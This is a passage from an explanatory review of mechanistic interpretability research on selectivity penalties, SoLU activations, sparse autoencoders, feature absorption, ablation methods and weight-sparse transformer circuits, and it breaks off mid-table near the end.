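Here $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the average index over the units in every convolutional layer. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. Earlier studies had mostly removed units from trained networks, which can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

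They trained three networks: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each setting had 20 runs. Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No clear change |
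| ResNet20 | 2.5 times lower | No clear change |
| ResNet20 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 version | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 version | 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more than penalising it did. Even the weakest reward significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the strongest brought it down to about 25%. At a strength where accuracy had already fallen, most units were still active for at least 80% of images, so the reward had not simply silenced units for most images, which would also produce a high selectivity index.

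In follow-up work by the same researchers, rewarding selectivity made networks more resistant to images designed to fool them, while penalising it made them more resistant to natural distortions.

### Had the selectivity only moved?

A network could keep the penalty low by encoding selectivity in combinations of units. Suppose unit A averages 1.1 for cats and 1.0 for dogs, and unit B averages 1.0 for both. Their selectivity indices are 0.05 and 0, so neither looks selective. But A minus B averages 0.1 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives an index of 1. A later layer can compute that difference with two weights.

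Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether penalising selectivity in single units had moved it into combinations of units. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding the combinations of units that match best, so rotating the units makes no difference. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from single units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalised one. Penalised networks were significantly further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength for ResNet20 and at all but the weakest for ResNet18, and the distance grew with the penalty. This rules out a pure rotation, though a network could have moved some of its selectivity and also changed in other ways.

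In a second, more informative check, they searched each layer for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. In both networks, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced the selectivity available in any direction, not just in single units. This is the most direct evidence in these studies against relocation.

This result may not hold generally, for two reasons. First, in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Those layers feed the output, which has to separate the classes, so they must contain strongly selective directions however selective their single units are. If the penalty made the units in those layers less selective, as it did on average across the network, some of the relocation that Leavitt and Morcos were testing for probably happened there. Second, the check covers only linear combinations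 of units, but later layers can also extract information nonlinearly.

The check also concerns networks trained to have *less* selective units, while most interpretability constraints push the other way. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, accuracy fell, which suggests that the networks couldn't simply make their units selective and keep their old computation elsewhere. The reward applied to every convolutional unit, so few unconstrained parts of the network could carry that computation. A constraint on a single layer, or one that the network can bypass, leaves far more room to move it. The accuracy figures don't show whether the remaining correct answers depended on the selective units.

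### Removing the selective units

Ablation tests more directly whether a network depends on its class-selective units, at least in ordinary networks. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) set units to zero one after another in ResNet-50, a larger network, on ImageNet, either in random order or starting with the most class-selective. In the early and middle parts of the trained network, removing selective units hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. In the last part it hurt more, as expected so close to the output. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that networks with more selective units did not generalise better, and sometimes did worse.

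A clean unit is therefore not necessarily an important one. But overall accuracy can miss the importance of such units. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a unit that responds to only one of them can directly affect about one image in 1,000, even if the network can't recognise that class without it. A random unit is likely to be active for many more classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class the unit responded to most, while gains on other classes hid the loss in overall accuracy. Several units may also do the same job, so removing one may not reduce accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who removed whole groups of units and found signs that selectivity was useful.

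The effect of penalising selectivity also depends on when the penalty starts. Ranadive and colleagues found that penalising it from the start of training made the finished network significantly less accurate, while waiting until epoch 5 (the fifth pass through the training data) had only a small effect. In the early and middle parts of the network, selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs and then fell to a lower level. Removing selective units generally did more damage during that early peak than later, although removing random units did more damage throughout.

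Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units begin as a crude shortcut. Early in training, the first and last parts of the network represent images in similar ways, so the last layers can use class information passed almost directly from the first. As the network learns more complex features, it relies less on those units, but many of them remain. This explanation is speculative because the researchers did not establish how the early selective units help. If it is right, most of the computation can move away from units that once mattered and still look meaningful during ordinary training, even without an interpretability constraint.

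## Sparse activations in language models

Image networks lost accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selective units in them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar drop in performance in language models and found a way to reverse it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they explain why they suspected that this fix had also brought back mixed features.

### Making neurons compete

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. In an MLP layer, an activation function turns each neuron's input into its activation. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

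$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The softmax values of a layer add up to 1, so a neuron can only get a larger share if others get smaller ones. Take four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the softmax values are 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the small inputs shrink almost to zero.

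If the inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron gets a share of one quarter and the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a signal spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25% of its size. If the inputs are (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a signal in one neuron keeps 95%. The researchers hoped this difference would lead training to give features their own neurons.

In preliminary experiments, the neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this loss if superposition had been improving the models' performance.

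### What LayerNorm brought back

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. This removed the performance loss. In models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, SoLU improved or worsened performance by no more than a 5% change in model size would.

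The researchers had added the LayerNorm to keep activations at a sensible scale and make training easier, but it also undoes much of the suppression. In a layer of 72 neurons, half with an input of 1 and half with 0, SoLU shrinks each 1 to about 0.02. Four of those neurons might output (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0). Their average and standard deviation are both 0.01, so LayerNorm turns them into (1, −1, 1, −1). The much stronger pattern (2, 0, 2, 0) has an average and standard deviation of 1, so LayerNorm passes the same vector to the next layer.

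This holds generally, because softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total and LayerNorm cancels any common factor:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

A model trained with $x \cdot e^x$ in place of SoLU would compute exactly the same outputs. SoLU's division by the total changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues examined.

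LayerNorm only partly reverses SoLU's effect, since large activations still suppress small ones on the same input. With inputs (0, 1, 0, 1), the second and third neurons differ by 2 after SoLU and LayerNorm. With (4, 1, 0, 1), they differ by only 0.03. A pattern of small activations therefore keeps its full strength only when no neuron is strongly active. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some features in SoLU models have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present, while others are spread over many neurons and take effect when the first kind are absent.

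### Rating the neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, members of the team rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

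In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% (20 neurons) and 42% (25 neurons), a difference that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of that size, so some of the gain probably came from the LayerNorm.

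Some neurons passed a stricter check: their apparent meaning matched their effect on the output. In a one-layer model, researchers can read a neuron's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights. One such neuron fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and its weights raised the probability of random-looking strings in mixed case and lowered that of common English words.

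The ratings used activations from before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after it. Elhage and colleagues examined this difference in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, though the team had the same strong impression from looking at others.

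In a note added after publication, they were more pessimistic about the ratings. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would also indicate whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for models designed to have clean large activations. SoLU is such a design, so the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how many of its neurons have a single meaning.

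### A gain with a hidden cost

Elhage and colleagues called SoLU "a double-edged sword" but still considered it an improvement. With it, they could interpret many features they had been unable to find before, including in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They also warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly believe they understood all the features.

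Critics thought this danger outweighed the gain. SoLU models performed as well as ordinary ones, so the critics suspected that the mixing had only moved. They also suspected that a model that only looks interpretable could be more dangerous than one nobody claims to understand.

Which side is right depends on the researcher's goal. To find out what kinds of features a language model has, it is better to have 60 readable neurons in 100 than 35, even if the others have become harder to read. But the critics have the better argument when the goal is to show that a model does *not* represent something, because a search of the readable neurons would miss features spread over small activations.

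The evidence for relocation is also circumstantial, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Performance returned when the LayerNorm made superposition possible again, but a LayerNorm can also improve performance by making training more stable. Removing the small activations and measuring how much worse the model predicts text would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why sparser activations were not enough

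The same group later tried much stronger constraints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs several active neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability equally among three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron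 that fires on two features, even without superposition.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning. *Sparse Transformer* shows that sparse activations can still help, since its neurons mostly have one meaning.

The argument depends on the loss function. If the model were trained to minimise squared error instead, the neuron that fires only on A and the neuron that fires on A and B would both have an average loss of 0.5, so training would not favour the mixed one. A second network that describes a language model's activations can be trained on squared error, although language models themselves are not.

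### Describing a model without changing it

That second network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations $x$ from a finished model and computes a long list of numbers $f_i$, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction and $b$ is a constant. Together, the directions form its dictionary. Training minimises

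$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping its own units, the $f_i$, few and small. Many later versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active units.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. When the researchers subtracted the unit's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity most closely matched the unit's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

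SoLU and the losses that train concept bottlenecks act on a model while it learns, so they can change how it computes. A sparse autoencoder is trained on a finished model and doesn't change it, so it can't move the model's reasoning elsewhere. But the autoencoder's dictionary is also constrained to be sparse, which affects where information appears in its description of the model. Someone who reads only the clean-looking units can therefore miss information, much as someone who reads only the large activations of a SoLU model can.

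The Arabic unit already missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another unit for Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that the sparsity penalty can cause such gaps. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word is *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An obvious dictionary has one unit for each, so both are active on "short". A dictionary can pay less by merging "starts with S" into the unit for "short" and keeping the general unit silent on that word:

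| Word | Obvious dictionary | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | S unit at 1 | 1 | S unit at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | S unit at 1, "short" unit at 1 | 2 | "short" unit at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged unit has to reach 1.41 because the sum of the two directions has length $\sqrt{2}$ and each dictionary direction has length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The absorbing one scores better, although its S unit now means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*".

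Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, which can happen whenever one feature implies another. In a small experiment, they gave an autoencoder four perpendicular features in a space of 50 dimensions, so superposition played no part. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When they changed the data so that a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the unit for the general feature did not activate whenever the specific feature was present.

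They then found the same thing in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Unit 6510 of one dictionary seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Unit 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as that of unit 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S information.

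Two ablations showed that the model was using this information. Setting unit 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short", and no other unit had a comparable effect. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from unit 1085, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. The model represented the first letter of "short" in a direction that a simple linear classifier could read, but in the description this information was part of a unit with a different label.

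Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that average rates on the first-letter task reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues think they underestimated the problem, because their measure misses cases where several units share the absorbed feature or where the main unit is only weakly active. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, since the measure relies on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. The measure also covers only spelling, and only the layers before the model moves the letter information to a later position in the text.

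Common quality scores can miss absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a unit for words starting with S that responds to 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. In its tests, larger dictionaries rebuilt activations more accurately, and their units' behaviour was easier to predict from a short description. But absorption got worse with size in every design except the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Chanin and colleagues point out that such missed cases matter most when somebody relies on a unit to detect behaviour such as deception.

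### Reconstruction error

Absorbed information is at least somewhere in the dictionary. Other information is missing from it altogether. The reconstruction error is the difference

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

between the model's real activations and the rebuilt ones. Steerling-8B's residual is a similar remainder, but Guide Labs trained that model to keep it small. Nothing trained an ordinary language model to suit a dictionary that somebody fits afterwards.

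Researchers usually report an autoencoder's error as a share of the activations' variance, which can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of several language models, a few enormous values cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an autoencoder that captures it perfectly but misses a third of the rest leaves only 0.03% unexplained. This is close to what they measured in Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they compared, this share ranged from 12% to 33%.

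Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a curve to the error for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. By that curve, a dictionary of 16,000 units leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, a dictionary of a million leaves about 22%, and further growth levels off near 19%. The last figure is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that no method could get below 19%. But large dictionaries also mostly failed on the same passages as small ones, so the error is not random noise that more units would average away.

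Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. Running the model on the rebuilt activations made its predictions worse. When they added back one part of the error at a time, each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The model therefore uses what the dictionary leaves out, including the second part, which seems to contain fewer features that a sparse autoencoder could learn.

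### How much behaviour the error carries

The share of variance explained can differ from the share of behaviour explained. To measure the latter, researchers build attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model affect a particular answer. They often use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. The graph includes the transcoders' errors as "error nodes". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these nodes make the resulting replacement model behave exactly like the original, but only on the input for which the errors were computed. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the named units explain the answer.

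Two scores measure how much the graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of influence, across individual connections, that comes from named units. The replacement score is the share that travels from the input to the answer along paths that avoid error nodes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of an 18-layer model in which completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through an error node at some point. A gap of about this size is expected if errors can enter at every step, because the average path had 2.3 steps and $0.80^{2.3}$ is 0.60.

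*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for transcoders on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, Anthropic researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this was their judgement and not a measurement.

Removing the errors is a more direct test. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model, while removing them from attention and MLP layers did less damage.

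The named units can still affect a model's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested tasks in which a model has to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. The researchers left the reconstruction error in place and set only a few selected units to zero. On one task, removing nine units cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine randomly chosen units with similar activity left it at 93.6%. The model clearly depended on what the nine selected units described, but because the error stayed in place throughout, the test can't show whether those units would have been enough without it.

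The size of the error is also a poor guide to its importance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) took a model that had learned to use software tools and replaced its activations with reconstructions from each of 48 dictionaries. Tool use improved with all 48, and the size of the improvement was almost unrelated to the dictionary's error during training (a correlation of 0.08). Much of what the dictionaries left out was evidently unnecessary for using tools. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders on a small Gemma model and found that lower reconstruction error was not associated with better predictions of how units would jointly affect the model's behaviour.

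But a small part of an activation can matter a lot. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers isolated the part of a concept's direction that most affected the model's next words. This part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they exchanged it for the same part of another concept's direction, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they exchanged the remainder instead, the other concept appeared there in 5% of trials. A dictionary that misses a third of the variance could therefore miss nearly everything relevant to an answer or almost nothing.

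### Different descriptions of the same model

Delisle and Tan give an especially clear example of the description varying while the model stays the same. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. They then ranked each autoencoder's units by how much removing a unit worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important units had no counterpart in another run, whereas about 27 would be expected to have none if the 50 units were picked at random.

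The cause was again the dominant direction. An autoencoder can represent it with one unit, or with several units that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, and every run found a different set. Removing one unit from such a set breaks the cancellation and leaves a stray signal that the model never produced. When Delisle and Tan kept the dominant direction intact and removed only a unit's other components, this still caused 88 to 100% of the damage. So this ablation mostly measured how the autoencoder had divided up the activations. When they took the dominant direction out before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 units recurred across runs in the affected models.

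Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the directions are right either. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only three of its 3,200 known directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with nearly random directions can preserve a language model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones. Such scores show that a dictionary can preserve the information the model uses, but not that its units correspond to the model's own features.

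The opposite case, in which the model changes and the description stays the same, arises when people edit a model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used transcoders trained on a language model to study that model after researchers had altered a single fact in its weights. On prompts about the altered fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. *Circuit-Diff* attributes the gap between the two drops to the error nodes, which carried what the old transcoders could no longer describe. The new computation was therefore largely outside the named units, although nothing had trained the model to avoid them. Training the transcoders further on the edited model, using general text, did not restore the replacement score.

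## Ablation tests in language models with sparse weights

A sparse autoencoder always reconstructs a language model's activations with some error. Researchers can avoid this error by training the model itself with sparse weights and reading its units directly. They can then ablate those units to test whether the units account for the model's answers.

### Three ways to remove a unit

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Suppose a model trained on Python code has a unit whose activation is 11 inside a string that began with a double quote and 9 inside one that began with a single quote. Later layers make a closing double quote more likely if the activation is above 10 and a closing single quote more likely if it is below 10.

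| Method | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A very strong preference for single quotes |
| Mean ablation | 10, the average | No preference |
| Resample ablation | 9 or 11, from another input | The right quote half the time |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but in these models it sends a false signal instead of removing the unit's information. Mean ablation removes the information, but the average may be a value that the unit never has. Resampling uses only real values but adds noise. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses resampling to test explanations of a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a unit's value with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss.

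The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. When a model must choose between two names, an average over the task's own prompts still contains the information that a name comes next, while an average over general text mostly doesn't. A circuit, meaning a small set of connected units that performs a task, can therefore look complete only because the "removed" units still supply that information.

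Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the choice of ablation method can affect results. One published circuit completes the documentation of Python functions. When its discoverers resampled the attention heads outside it, the circuit gave the right word for 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. A post about the same work reports a very different result after ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads.

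### Sufficient and necessary

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by removing everything else, and whether it is necessary by removing only the circuit. Suppose two routes, A and B, carry the type of quote to the output, and researchers have found only A.

| How the model uses the routes | Keep only A | Remove only A |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Works, so A is sufficient | Works, so A is not necessary |
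| It needs both routes | Fails, so A is not sufficient | Fails, so A is necessary |

A model could have two routes to an answer, one readable and one unreadable. If either route is enough on its own, a sufficiency test of the readable route would never reveal the unreadable one. If the model needs both, a necessity test would make the readable route look decisive even though the unreadable one is also essential. The ablations of class-selective units in image networks tested only necessity.

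### Models with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on small transformers they trained at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of non-zero weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

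One component, a dense table, is exempt from the constraint. It adds a score to each possible next token based on the current token alone. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about four million entries. The table lets the model bypass the constraint only in a limited way, because it can't use anything earlier in the text. For example, it can't help the model track which kind of quote opened a string.

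Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The search gave every node an on-off switch and minimised the task loss plus a penalty for each active node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training data.

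The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar training loss. They were sufficient for the task, but the search had selected them for that. It also rescaled each circuit's final scores, and Gao and colleagues aren't sure this is justified. The necessity test is more informative because the search didn't optimise for it. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, which an equally good hidden route elsewhere in the model would have prevented.

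### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two values from the opening quote. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote, and a "quote type" value is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back through the text. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to $e^{qk}$, where $q$ is a nearly constant query and $k$ is a key that comes from the quote detector. If $qk$ is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens, the quote gets 88% of the weight.
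3. The head copies the quote type to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative one a single quote.

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this circuit uses nine. Some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not, so the explanation covers only what they do in this task.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to close two. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it close two lists when only one was open. This is better evidence than a pruned circuit's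 score, because the explanation correctly predicted new mistakes by the unpruned model. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

The circuits for harder tasks were less clean. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, and some nodes carried information in their exact values, as soft concepts do. The circuits also didn't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that researchers can replace irrelevant nodes with any value from the training data, and swap values that supposedly have the same meaning, without hurting the model's performance. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is a weaker test but seldom makes a circuit look better than it is.

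Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off but were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. With SoLU, performance recovered once a LayerNorm allowed mixing again, which gave reason to suspect that the mixing had only moved. Sparse models keep much of their disadvantage, as one would expect if they had fewer places where mixing could go undetected.

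### Bridges to an ordinary model

Since nobody will run a frontier model with sparse weights, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. During training, they ran text through the early layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and penalised any change in the predictions. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers allows 256 mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but the training covered only those with a single switch.

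They then changed the quote-type channel in a sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of outputting a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

These edits show that the bridge can find a direction that affects the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way, because changing any direction that encodes the type could have this effect. To establish that, researchers would have to translate the whole circuit, show that removing it from the dense model breaks the task, and use it to predict the dense model's mistakes. They would also have to check that whatever the bridge fails to translate doesn't affect the answer.

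The circuits may not match. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a dense model's attention sparse. On two tasks in GPT-2, the most important attention connections before and after this training had limited overlap, though more than chance would predict. According to the paper, this is expected because the training is meant to reorganise the computation.

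### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that the pruning search had found circuits the models didn't use.

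In the most striking test, the circuit had to complete a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" with a nonsense rule, predicting "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting "she" or "he". The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn this rule, so it shouldn't contain a circuit for it at all.

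The search can choose 30 nodes from 10,000 in more than $10^{87}$ ways. Suppose that for female names, one node adds 3 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 3. The two cancel out in the full model, but a search that keeps the first and deletes the second creates a preference for "when" that the full model doesn't have.

Drori also compared the same parts of the model before and after pruning. In the full model, an attention head attended specifically to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on all tokens except names. Some nodes changed roles. One separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. Another node is weaker evidence of a changed role. It was negative for female names after pruning and positive for male names before, but it was higher for male names in both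 cases, so pruning may only have shifted its values.

The last test was about new inputs. The model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people, and the search used only prompts in which the two had different genders. Two rules fit those prompts equally well:

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
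| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same. This is the strongest of the four results because it shows that the circuit and the model behave differently on ordinary sentences.

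Normalisation contributed to the problem. Suppose the kept nodes add 1 towards the right answer and the whole activation has size 10, so their contribution after normalisation is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the whole activation to size 2, the same nodes contribute 0.5. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger. These circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

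Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments, but praised the evidence that nodes had changed their behaviour.

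Another reply proposed a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary tries to make the loss as high as possible by choosing which of the others to remove. In the example with "when", the adversary would leave the subtracting node in place and the false circuit would fail. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

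As Drori notes in the post, the results count against the pruning search, not against training with sparse weights. They cast the most doubt on the figure of 16, because it comes from comparing the smallest circuits a search can find. The quote and bracket circuits have more support, since Gao and colleagues also checked them by hand and against the intact model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

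In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model over a large text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters.

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applies. Let $L_0$ be the original loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored under rule $f$. Then

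$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\varnothing} - L_f}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

They also computed the "inverse", the same fraction with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A rule that picks 40% of positions at random would score about 0.4.

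Removing one weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" reversed the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Reliable over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
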